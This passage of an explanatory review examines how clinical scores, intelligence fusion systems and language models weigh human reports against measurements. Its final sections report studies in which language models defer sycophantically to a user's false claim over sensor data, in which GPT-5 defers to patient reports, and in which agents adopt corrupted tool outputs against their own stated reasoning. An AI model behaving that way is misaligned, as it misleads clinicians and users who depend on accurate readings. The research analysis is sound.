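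*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) proposes predicting future treatments alongside the risk, so that a doctor could see that an estimate of 20% depends on the patient getting antibiotics and fluids. The paper also cites earlier work that counts either a bad event or a treatment as the outcome. Under that definition, all 100 patients with a note in the worked example would have the outcome, compared with 4% of the others if none of them got treatment. The risk ratio would be 25 instead of 10. This overcorrects, because a mistaken concern that leads to treatment counts as much as a correct one.

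Dyagilev and Saria suggest asking clinicians which of two patient states is more severe and training a model to reproduce their rankings. These comparisons depend less on the effects of later treatment. For their sepsis score, however, they used a clinical guideline to generate the comparisons automatically, and Schamoni and colleagues list that score among those whose inputs also define the label.

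### Knee X-rays with pain as the label

US researchers showed in 2021 how much can change when a patient's report becomes the label. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress, or damage that the grade misses. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and is based on decades-old research on white British populations.

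The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They rated their pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone, using 25,049 observations of 2,877 people, and tested it on 11,320 observations of the other 1,295. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the image, which helped it learn medically relevant patterns.

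They then measured how much of the pain gap between groups remained among knees of equal severity, judged either by the radiologists' grade or by the network.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for radiologists' grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
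| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

For race, the network's grades accounted for 4.7 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grades did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The researchers also simulated a rule that considers a knee for surgery if it has both severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

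The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it used. All of the patients came from one research project, so the researchers called for tests in independent populations. When they trained the network on data from four of the project's five sites and tested it on the fifth, the reduction in the racial gap averaged 31%, compared with 7% for the grade.

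The network may have partly recognized race from the X-rays, in which case adjusting for its predictions would shrink the gap even without any hidden damage. The researchers found that the predictions still correlated with pain within racial groups, so the network must have learned something else too, but race could still have contributed. Better evidence comes from a version trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned directly that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers credit the difference to diversity in the training data, though recognition of race could also explain part of it.

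The study used questionnaire scores, not free text, and the network never received patients' reports as input. It is relevant here because anyone who took the old standard, the radiologists' grade, as the truth would have had to attribute most of the extra pain to something outside the knee, when some of it was visible in the X-ray.

### Bias and gaming in reported outcomes

One objection to using reported outcomes as labels is that they are unreliable. Two people with the same pain may give it different scores, and if groups differ in how they score pain, a model will learn that difference when its inputs reveal group membership. Doctors' judgments also vary. The Mannheim doctors agreed well on sepsis but showed only slight agreement on whether a patient had a suspected infection. They had also seen the laboratory results, so their opinions weren't fully independent of the measurements.

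People can also game a reported outcome. A patient who knows that a pain score decides who gets surgery has a reason to exaggerate, and a hospital that must publish its patients' pain scores has a reason to discourage complaints. The knee study's design limits this problem, because a patient can't change the network's reading of an X-ray by reporting more pain. If exaggeration in the training data is unrelated to anything in the images, it mostly adds noise. The simulated surgery rule was easier to game because it also required severe reported pain.

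Labels computed from records have these problems too. A Sepsis-3 label depends on when doctors order antibiotics and cultures, and Kamran and colleagues note that US quality measures give hospitals an incentive to treat sepsis early. A change in that incentive can therefore change the label even if the patients are the same. Death is much harder to misreport, but it is rare on an ordinary ward, and when treatment prevents a death, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

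The best label therefore depends on the decision the aid supports. Oxygen readings may be enough for an aid that predicts who will need a ventilator. An aid that tells a doctor which patients to visit overnight needs an outcome that includes pain, confusion and withdrawal. Someone other than the nurse who wrote the note should observe these, preferably someone who hasn't read it. Otherwise the note would predict a label it had helped determine, just as bilirubin predicts a liver score that is calculated from it.

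## Fusion systems that set source reliability by hand

People who build fusion systems for intelligence services often decide in advance how far to trust each source and record that judgment as a grade or a number. They do this because the service may have no track record for an informant, whereas a hospital model can learn its weights from thousands of past patients. Setting reliability by hand makes any discount on human reports easy to find, but someone still has to justify the discount.

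Information fusion specialists call reports by informants and analysts soft data, and sensor output hard data. Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality*, trace information fusion back to combining data from sensors that tracked moving objects, often military targets. Fusion systems began to use human sources, websites and news media later. Engineers can usually find a sensor's error rate by testing it against known targets, but a person often has to judge how far to trust an informant.

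### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the best-known grading system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. The code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The labels below are the ones the US Army used in the 1970s.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
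| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The Admiralty code grades each report with a letter, based on the source's record, and a number, based on how well the content fits other information. Graders are supposed to choose the two independently, so an improbable story from a usually reliable informant gets B5. A new informant gets an F, which means only that there is no record yet. A fusion system that needs a numerical reliability value for this informant has to get it from somewhere other than the grade.

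In practice, the two grades tend to match. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and 74% were B2. Many of the reports may have deserved a B2, but a grade shared by nearly three-quarters of them does little to separate good reports from bad ones. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer for credibility nearly half the time, and a flow diagram meant to guide them didn't help.

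Samet asked 37 Army captains for the probability that a report was true, given its grade. For a "fairly reliable" source with no credibility grade, the answers ranged from 40% to 80%. If an attack had seemed as likely as not before such a source reported one, the lowest answer would make it slightly less likely, and the highest would quadruple its odds. The captains agreed much more on how the grades ranked, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between them.

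The credibility number influenced the captains more than the reliability letter did. On average, they gave a confirmed report from a completely reliable source (A1) a 96% chance of being true, a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) 75%, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) 38%. One step on the credibility scale changed their estimates about as much as two steps on the reliability scale.

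A fusion system that relies heavily on credibility grades can count sensor evidence twice, as a decision aid can when a nurse reads the monitor before writing a report. Suppose an officer gives an informant's report of a convoy a low credibility grade of 5 because drone footage shows an empty road. If the system then combines the report with the same footage, the footage lowers the estimated probability of a convoy twice. Footage that confirmed the report would instead raise the estimate twice. To avoid this, the officer would have to grade the report without using any evidence that the system also receives directly.

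People may also read the same code differently on different occasions. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to rate codes such as A1 and A5, with no report attached, and repeated most of the questions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that analysts' answers were less consistent when the letter and number clashed, as in A5. But its scoring method tended to give lower errors to extreme answers, which people also give to matching codes such as A1.

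With a new scoring method, both groups answered most consistently for codes with a moderate clash, such as A3. The researchers found the same pattern when they rescored the earlier data. However, the new method slightly penalizes extreme answers, so it could be biased in the opposite direction, and they consider the evidence inconclusive. The analysts and the public gave broadly similar ratings. This may mean that training makes little difference, though analysts don't necessarily have much experience with the code.

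In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that existing grading methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". They recommend numeric probabilities as part of more flexible guidelines. If an officer who means 80% writes "80%", nobody can read it as 40%. The officer can still be wrong about the source, but the service can later check how many reports rated 80% turned out to be true.

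### Discounting a source and combining it with another

Dempster–Shafer theory, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, is one way to use such numbers in a fusion system. Each source divides a total of 1 into shares, called masses, among the possible answers. It can also leave some mass unassigned to any particular answer.

Shafer's discounting multiplies a source's masses by a reliability factor between 0 and 1 and makes the remainder undecided:

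new mass for an answer = factor × old mass

new undecided mass = factor × old undecided mass + (1 − factor)

Suppose an analyst assigns 0.8 to "threat" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while a sensor assigns 0.8 to "no threat" and leaves 0.2 undecided. The system's designer gives the analyst a factor of 0.75 and doesn't discount the sensor. The analyst's mass for a threat falls to 0.6, and 0.4 is now undecided. Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other:

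| | Sensor: no threat (0.8) | Sensor: undecided (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst: threat (0.6) | 0.48, contradiction | 0.12, threat |
| Analyst: undecided (0.4) | 0.32, no threat | 0.08, undecided |

The rule drops the contradictory 0.48 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.52, which gives 0.23 for a threat, 0.62 for no threat and 0.15 undecided. If the designer also gives the sensor a factor of 0.75, threat and no threat each get 0.375 and 0.25 is undecided. Neither report changed between the two cases, so the first result favored the sensor only because the designer assumed it was sound. That assumption may be right, but it needs evidence.

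The integration weight that a reliability factor produces depends on how certain the source is. When the system combines a source with an ordinary prior probability, a mass of 0.8 for a threat multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. A reliability factor of 0.75 reduces the mass to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. The change in log-odds falls from 1.61 to 0.92, so the integration weight is 0.57. For an analyst who assigns 0.99 to a threat, the same factor gives a weight of only 0.29. A factor of 0.75 never lets a source multiply the odds by more than 4, however certain the source is. This limit is reasonable if there is a 25% chance that the source is uninformative, but a designer who thinks of 0.75 as a mild discount may not expect it.

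Small differences in trust can greatly change the result when both sources are nearly certain. Suppose a witness assigns 0.99 to a van and 0.01 to a truck, while camera software assigns 0.99 to a car and 0.01 to a truck. Dempster's rule gives the truck a mass of 1, because it is the only answer to which both sources assign any mass, even though each assigns it only 0.01. If both sources are discounted by 10% (a factor of 0.9), the van and the car tie at 0.47 each and the truck gets 0.01. If only the witness is discounted by 10%, the car gets 0.99.

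### A suspected car bomb

*Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (Dezert and Smarandache, 2010) shows the effects of such choices in a more complicated case. It works through eleven versions of a solution to a problem posed by Simon Maskell and John Lavery.

The exercise is to decide whether to evacuate a building. The police are watching a man who drives a customized white Toyota. Ten minutes ago, a camera filmed a white Toyota 200 meters from the building and heading toward it. An analyst with ten years' experience concludes from the video that the man is probably near the building now. An automatic number-plate reader, using the same video, gives a 30% probability that the car is his. Five minutes ago, another camera filmed a similar car 15 km away, and an analyst who is new to the job concludes that the man is unlikely to be near the building.

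Dezert and Smarandache think the experienced analyst's reliability should be above 75% and set it to 1 as a first approximation. They have no information about the plate reader's reliability but also set it to 1, reasoning that people use such a device because they consider it valuable. In a later version, both have a factor of 0.75 and the new analyst has 0.25. The plate reader always has the same reliability factor as the experienced analyst, even though only the analyst has a stated record. Another version discounts the sources by importance instead, with factors of 1 for the plate reader, 0.9 for the experienced analyst and 0.5 for the new analyst. The advice is still to evacuate.

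The main combination rule returns contradictory mass to the answers that caused the contradiction, in proportion to their masses, instead of dropping it. Each danger then gets a range, from the mass that implies the danger to all the mass that doesn't rule it out.

| Version | Man or car near the building | Man and car both near |
|---|---|---|
| All sources fully reliable | 0.35 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.80 |
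| Sources discounted for reliability | 0.36 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.84 |
| Background information nearly ignored | 0.78 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| No background information | 0.81 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.30 |

Discounting the sources hardly changed the ranges, and the advice in both cases was to evacuate. The background information and the definition of danger mattered more. With little or no background information, the advice was to evacuate if either the man or the car could be dangerous alone, but not if the danger required both. The plate reader suggests the car isn't his, but the experienced analyst thinks he is nearby, so he may have come without it.

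How Dezert and Smarandache turned the reports into masses also had a large effect. The background information was only that the man drives a white Toyota. They encoded it as certainty that both the man and his car were involved, which the plate reader was supposed to help establish.

They encoded the new analyst's doubt as a mass of 0.25 for the man being near the building and 0.75 undecided, with none for him being elsewhere. Combining the two analysts' reports then raised the mass for "near" from 0.75 to 0.81, so a report that the man was probably elsewhere strengthened the case for evacuation. The plate reader's 30%, by contrast, became 0.3 for the car being his and 0.7 against. If the analysts' reports had been encoded the same way, one as 0.75 for and 0.25 against and the other as the reverse, they would have cancelled out. No reliability factor could correct this error, because discounting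 can weaken a report but can't reverse its meaning.

Dezert and Smarandache also compared the plate reader with the two analysts, using the background information in both cases. The range for the broader danger was 0.81 to 1 with the analysts and 0 to 1 with the plate reader. Dezert and Smarandache recommend trusting the analysts because their range is narrower. But a narrow range only shows that the sources left little mass undecided, and they could still be wrong. The plate reader's range was wide because its masses didn't include the car's location, even though the video showed the car close to the building. This comparison also differs from the exercise's question, which was whether the experienced analyst was worth more than the plate reader and the new analyst together.

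The exercise is therefore a poor example of a system that favors sensors over people. One version gave the plate reader more importance than either analyst, but Dezert and Smarandache still recommended trusting the analysts. Their solution is weak mostly in how it represented each source's report.

### Estimating reliability from past reports

Designers don't have to guess the factors if they have past cases with known answers. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning*, calculate a source's reliability by comparing its predictions with the correct answers in training data:

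reliability = 1 − ½ × average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer

With two possible answers, a source that always assigns 80% probability to the correct one has a reliability of 0.96. A source that always assigns 50% to each has a reliability of 0.75, and one that is always certain and always wrong has a reliability of 0. The scale is easy to misread because a source that provides no information can score 0.75.

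Hu and colleagues therefore also use the share of its mass that a source commits rather than leaves undecided. The discount factor is the square root of the product of this share and the reliability. If a source with a reliability of 0.96 leaves 0.8 of its mass undecided, its factor is √(0.96 × 0.2), or 0.44, and its committed mass falls from 0.2 to 0.09. The source already had limited influence because it committed little mass, and the formula reduces that influence further. This could be a problem for human reports, because a careful witness who admits to being unsure would lose more weight than an equally accurate one who doesn't.

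On eight standard datasets, the method classified 87.02% of cases correctly without discounting and 87.34% with it. Reliability alone gave 87.28%, while the share of committed mass alone lowered accuracy to 86.65%. The sources were columns in tables of measurements and coded data, so the small gain doesn't show how much the method would help with free-text reports.

Learned factors also depend on the source of the correct answers. *A Survey on Social-Physical Sensing* (Rashid, Wei and Wang, 2021) describes a design in which software finds reports of events such as fires on social media and sends drones to check them with cameras and thermal scanners. The system can then use the results to filter out unreliable users. This works well for a burning building, but correct reports can count as errors when the drones can't detect the event, just as they can when outcome labels miss some kinds of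 deterioration. If 90 of a resident's 100 reports are true, but the drones can detect only 50 of those 90 events because the others involve smells, sounds or threats, the system would estimate the resident's reliability at 50% instead of 90%.

Rashid and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of source explains why this can happen. A physical sensor detects only what it was built for, while a person can report almost anything. A surveillance camera can estimate the size of a crowd, but people's posts are more likely to explain why the crowd is there. People's reports can also be biased, and many users may repeat the same rumor. Like copied notes, repeated posts aren't independent reports, and a reliability factor for each user doesn't correct for that.

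### When organizations ignore reports

Organizations sometimes discount human reports before any software could weigh them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites research which found that international relief organizations treated bystanders' messages as unverifiable and did not use them in decisions. It also discusses attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen whose staff had reported their locations to military forces. The attackers mistook the hospitals for military targets, which the paper attributes to human error. Sensors don't necessarily prevent such mistakes, because a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to make out a red cross or red crescent on a roof. A message from the hospital can identify the building.

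These cases show why a system should be able to use human reports, but not that AI models discount them. The experiments on the Admiralty code don't show this either, because they measured how people assign and read grades. To test an AI tool used in intelligence, researchers would need to give it the same informant's report with different sensor readings and compare its conclusions with what turned out to be true, which none of the studies discussed here did.

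### Earthquake reports and seismic instruments

Designers can specify how to combine human reports with sensor data without always ranking one above the other. For example, ShakeMap, a civilian system from the US Geological Survey, maps earthquake shaking. It combines instrument readings with residents' reports of what they felt, and weights them by their uncertainty.

Inverse-variance weighting, described earlier, gives an idea of how this works. In a made-up case, a town's shaking intensity is estimated at 5.5 from the nearest instrument, which is far away, with a typical error of 0.8. Residents' reports average 6.5, with a typical error of 0.4. The reports get a weight of 0.8 and the instrument 0.2, for a combined estimate of 6.3. If the town had its own instrument with a typical error of 0.2, the weights would be reversed.

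The method requires numerical reports and a realistic estimate of their error, including any tendency of frightened residents to overstate the shaking. Earthquake reports are easier to convert to numbers than most, because residents answer a standard questionnaire and many of them describe the same event, so their answers can be compared with nearby instruments. An informant's message about a parked car doesn't follow a questionnaire and is the only report of what it describes.

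## How language models settle conflicts between reports and measurements

A language model that receives a patient's vital signs and a nurse's note in one prompt has no reliability factor for either source that a designer could look up. Researchers instead find out which source the model follows with a conflict test, in which the two sources support different answers. In these tests, some models nearly always follow a person's claim over sensor data, while others follow numbers over a correct written summary. Much of the difference seems to come from how easily the model can read the numbers.

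### A user's claim against a motion sensor

A smartwatch might record the movements of someone walking while the wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested four open models on conflicts of this kind. Each item had four possible answers, including one that matched the sensor data and one that matched the user's claim. The sensor data was always right.

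The sensor data came in three formats. For motion, the model received 14 statistics from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, in lines such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". The smart-home items were event logs, with entries such as a kitchen motion sensor switching on at a given time. The health items gave labeled values with a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute for someone whose normal rate is 65.

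The table shows how often each model followed the sensor and how often it followed the user. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model | Raw motion numbers (sensor / user) | Smart-home events (sensor / user) | Labeled health values (sensor / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% / 100% | 10.4% / 89.6% | 55.0% / 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% / 90.3% | 10.4% / 83.3% | 5.0% / 11.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% / 100% | 8.3% / 91.7% | 25.0% / 0% |
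| Qwen3-35B | 0% / 99.3% | 37.5% / 62.5% | 51.7% / 10.0% |

The motion column combines two sets of items, and no model followed the sensor in more than 1.6% of cases in either set. The largest model did no better on motion data than the smallest. With labeled health values, both Qwen3 models favored the sensor. Llama and GLM mostly gave answers that neither source supported, so their results are weak evidence of which source they favor.

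The benchmark has 252 items: 144 on motion, 48 on smart homes and 60 on health. The abstract's figure of 576 conflict instances counts each motion item four times, once per model. The motion items are variations on only eight conflicts, such as walking against sitting. The effect is so large that this lack of variety hardly weakens the result for motion data, but it limits how far the result applies to other kinds of sensor.

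### Why raw numbers barely move the answer

Just before one of these models answers, its internal state is a list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The model rescales the arrow to a standard length, so only its direction matters. Each answer option also has a direction, and the model picks the option whose direction best matches the arrow's.

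Adding motion data or a claim to the prompt shifts the model's internal vector. The shift can change the answer only if part of it lies in the dimensions that separate the options. There are at most four such dimensions when there are four options. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the length of that part by the length of the whole shift. For example, a shift 10 units long with a relevant part 0.5 units long has a ratio of 0.05. A random shift in 4,096 dimensions would have a ratio of about 0.03.

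The share was between 0.03 and 0.08 for motion data and between 0.07 and 0.17 for the user's claim. The numbers changed the model's internal state, but mostly in ways that did not affect its choice of answer. This may be partly because language models split a number such as 0.2801 into fragments before processing it, which can destroy the information about its size.

However, the sensor data was slightly more useful than random noise. The share expected by chance is higher in models with fewer dimensions, and is about 0.04 for the two Qwen3 models. For motion data, only Llama's share was as low as chance, and the other three models' shares were somewhat higher. The measure doesn't show whether a push was toward the right answer.

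To test their account, the researchers shifted the model's internal vector toward the sensor's answer and away from the user's. This corrected 80.2% of the wrong answers, while random shifts corrected none of 802. But they had calculated the direction of the shift from the weights the model uses to score its answers, so a large enough shift was almost bound to work. The user's claim also shifts the vector, and a better test was to remove the part of that shift that affected the answer. Accuracy on the motion items then rose from almost nothing to between 4.7% and 30.0%, depending on the model and the set of items. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the claim evidently hadn't been suppressing a correct reading of the sensor.

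The account works less well for the health items. When their effects were measured separately, the claim shifted Qwen3-4B's answer more on average than the sensor data did, yet the model mostly followed the sensor data when it had both. The researchers' formula for the combined decision fits the actual decisions closely. But one of its terms comes from the model's response to both sources together, so the formula can't predict that response from the responses to each source alone.

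### Failure to read or deference to the user

A model may follow the user because it can't interpret the sensor data, or because it can but defers to the user anyway, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers can fix the first problem by presenting the data better, but that wouldn't stop a sycophantic model from deferring to the user.

The motion results seem to be due mostly to the models' failure to read the sensor data. Zhang and colleagues report that with no claim to contradict the sensor, two of the models chose the right answer in 28.6% to 40.5% of cases, apparently across all three formats, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

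In a made-up example of such poor reading, four activities are equally likely beforehand and the user claims a wrong one. From the motion data alone, a model gives the right activity a probability of 30% and each wrong one 23.3%, which favors the right activity over the user's answer by about 1.3 to 1. From the claim alone, the model gives the user's answer 95% and splits the rest evenly, which favors that answer over the right one by 57 to 1. If the model combines the two without discounting either, it still favors the user's answer by 44 to 1.

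This model would follow the user almost every time, even with an integration weight of 1 for both sources, because it would assign too little evidence strength to the sensor and perhaps too much to the claim. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), a study of conflicts between images and documents, makes the same distinction. It counts a choice as an integration error only if the choice contradicts the sum of the evidence strengths the model assigned to each source alone.

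Llama-3.1-8B was the only base model in the test, meaning it had not been trained to follow instructions or to give answers that people like. It still chose the user's answer in 90% of the motion items, so that kind of training can't be the whole explanation. But a base model may also just repeat words from the prompt. If the prompt and one of the options both contain "sitting", the model can match them without treating the user's report as reliable.

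A good control would put both sources into words. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) does this for speech by comparing conflicts between a recording and a text with conflicts between two texts that carry the same cues about reliability. Zhang and colleagues came close when they rewrote the sensor data as verbal descriptions. Llama's accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 4.0% to 15.5%. Qwen3-4B's stayed at 15.1% because losses on the smart-home and health items offset small gains on motion. The descriptions removed only part of the problem, and the rest could be due to deference or to descriptions that were still hard to interpret.

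Models also have trouble with ordinary clinical numbers. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models 1,624 questions about patients' measurements. Most models could find a value in the record more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% when comparing values or summarizing several of them. Extra training on medical text sometimes reduced a model's numeracy by more than 30%. On the fictional ward, a model that finds values well but compares them poorly could report the latest blood pressure correctly and miss that it had been falling all night.

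*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness in a heart failure study where the models had no user to defer to. Three small language models used records of 2,254 stays at a Paris hospital to predict which patients would die within three months of discharge. About 11% did. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted deaths that occurred with the share of actual deaths that the model predicted. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a model that predicted death for everyone would score about 20.

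| Model | Doctors' notes | Structured data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 0 | 22.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.4 | 19.7 | 21.1 |

All three language models did best with the notes alone and got worse when structured data was added, even though the structured data was at least as informative. A simple formula trained on the structured data reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.758 for the best trained model that used only notes and 0.838 for the best combination. The language models had failed to use the structured data. Turning the table into sentences didn't help much either. All three models then scored between 19.3 and 19.5, no better than predicting death for everyone, so the layout of the numbers was not the only difficulty.

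There is some evidence that more capable models defer to human reports. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that contradictions in medical cases flipped nine answers from GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. Three other leading models all stayed correct in five of those cases, so the cases weren't simply too hard. The paper suggests that GPT-5's training on human feedback made it defer to what patients report even when objective data contradicts them. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation, and nine cases is a small sample.

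*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a simulated patient who holds graded beliefs about the diagnosis. These beliefs are conclusions, so the test doesn't establish how a model treats an observation such as "I've been dizzy since breakfast".

### When the numbers are easy to read

The preference for words can disappear when interpreting the numbers takes no special knowledge. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of risk readings between 0 and 1, taken a minute apart, and asked them to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. A program also turned each series into a short summary without numbers, for example that the risk began slightly below the threshold, fell at a moderate pace and ended low. To create a conflict, the researchers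 paired a series with the summary of another that had the opposite outcome. They generated 2,000 cases for each setting.

All seven models did very well when given only the numbers or only the text summary, although Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were slightly weaker with numbers. When the two conflicted, the four Qwen3 models favored the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned toward the text, and Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. In several conditions where the summary was right, the larger Qwen3 models did worse than chance, so they were following the numbers rather than guessing. Size had no consistent effect among the Qwen3 models, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

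A Qwen3 model of the same size as one of these had followed the user's statement over raw motion data every time. A risk of 0.87 next to a threshold of 0.5 is easy to interpret, unlike a mean acceleration of 0.2801. The text was also different, because one study used a user's statement about their own activity and the other used an anonymous summary. Either difference could have contributed, but the comparison shows that a model family doesn't have one fixed preference for words or numbers.

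In these first conflicts, nothing in the prompt indicated which source was right, so no model could be expected to get more than half of the cases right. The results show that the models preferred one source, but not that this preference was a mistake. Carletti and colleagues then added cues that a sensible reader could use to judge which source was right.

The most effective cue was time. In one medical example, the question is about 14:34. Readings from 14:02 to 14:09 reach 0.98, while a summary of 14:26 to 14:33 describes a low risk. The more recent source was always right, and the models followed it much more consistently than they had followed either source before. This would favor the 2 a.m. note if the last vital signs were several hours old and the prompt included both times.

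Most models made more errors with cues about reliability than with the time cue. The researchers marked a summary as unreliable by adding that it came from partially corrupted data, and a series by deleting half of its readings. Some of the errors look reasonable. In one example, the remaining readings are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, while the summary describes a high risk. The benchmark counts trusting the readings over the summary as a mistake, but a careful person might well do so, because missing readings don't make the others wrong.

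The worst results came when the prompt included a forecast described as the output of an external tool that had analyzed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong, but Qwen3 and Gemma often followed it, and their accuracy was close to zero in some conditions. Llama and Mistral were much less affected. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found a similar weakness in 14 models that could search the web, run code or consult another language model. When researchers corrupted a tool's output, the models adopted the false result in more than a third of cases on average for every tool, and in 68.0% of cases for web search. Some did so even after questioning the result and stating the correct answer in their written reasoning.

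A ward's decision aid could easily put both a nurse's note and an early warning score calculated from the vital signs in the model's prompt. The model may then let the score override the note, even if it would have weighed the note properly against the vital signs themselves.

### Text against images, sound and signals

Some models take in images, sound or time series through a separate encoder instead of as text in the prompt. Researchers have found that many of these models rely too heavily on the accompanying text, a problem they call text dominance. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in ten combinations of model and benchmark by measuring how much attention a model gives to each token, or fragment of its input.

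In the last two layers of ChatTS-14B, a model for time series, a text token received 3.5 times as much attention as a series token. When the researchers repeated the series ten times, which added no information, the ratio rose to 16. They conclude that long, repetitive inputs dilute the model's attention. This fits their result for a model that reads graphs, a compact input, where a text token received only a fifth as much attention as a graph token. A monitor that sends a nearly identical reading every minute produces long, repetitive input.

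Attention is a poor guide to influence, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge and their data illustrates. They sorted questions about images by how strongly a model's attention favored the text. Among the fifth of questions where attention favored the text most, removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. They take this as a sign that the model attends least to images when its accuracy depends on them most. It also shows that an input can get little attention per token and still determine the answer.

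*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave six models an image and a sentence that disagreed slightly about the same quantity, then measured each source's influence by how close the models' answers were to it. The models' average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler in the image also fell furthest below their ideal weights, so poor reading probably explains part of the shortfall.

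An average weight may not show how a model reached each answer. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. A weight of 0.3 may therefore mean that the model copied the text most of the time and used the image the rest of the time, without ever blending the two. The models also did not always favor text. One model overweighted the image, at 0.70, when the image was clean and the sentence was exact. Barua and colleagues point out that a model can seem to have blind faith in text while giving images the greater integration weight, if the text is much stronger evidence.

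Text dominance favors text whether it comes from a person or an instrument. Models that process audio often follow a written statement over a recording that contradicts it. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) traced this to the parts of the network that process text, which actively suppress the influence of the audio. If a nurse's dictated remark reached such a model as audio and the monitor's readings as text, the model could follow the readings over the remark solely because of their format.

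### The order of the evidence

The order of the sources in a prompt can also change the answer. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six small models, three with images and three with speech recordings. They paired each image or recording with a false description, told the model to answer from the attachment, and then swapped the order of the two sources without changing anything else.

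With the attachment alone, the models answered 88.3% to 99.4% of the questions correctly. The false description lowered accuracy sharply in most cases, but less when the attachment came last. One speech model got 98.1% right from recordings of spoken commands alone, 20.2% with the false description after the recording and 47.7% with it before. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. Unrelated text had little effect in either position, so the gain came mostly from the conflict. In the image tests, most of the order effect remained when the prompt told the model to prioritize the image in a conflict.

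An earlier study, *Words or Vision*, found the opposite for one model, which relied more on text when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced this with another model and found that it likely happened because the earlier design moved the task instructions and a warning about the text along with the text. On 807 questions, putting the image last in that design lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 percentage points. When the instructions and warning stayed at the start, putting the image last raised that share by 9.5 points. A study that tests only one layout, or moves other parts of the prompt along with the evidence, can therefore give a misleading estimate of how much a model relies on text.

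Carletti and colleagues similarly found that, with text and numbers, the models were usually more accurate when the correct source came last, and that text gained more from that position than numbers did. The near-zero results with the false forecast occurred when the forecast came after the correct observations. Changing which of the letters A and B stood for a high risk, or which letter was listed first, changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average when the sources conflicted, but hardly affected it when the model had only one source.

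In hospital software, a template that lists vital signs below the nursing notes may give the vital signs more influence than one that lists them above. Ward staff would not know that the template had changed how much weight the software gave the notes.

### Calm patients with low blood pressure

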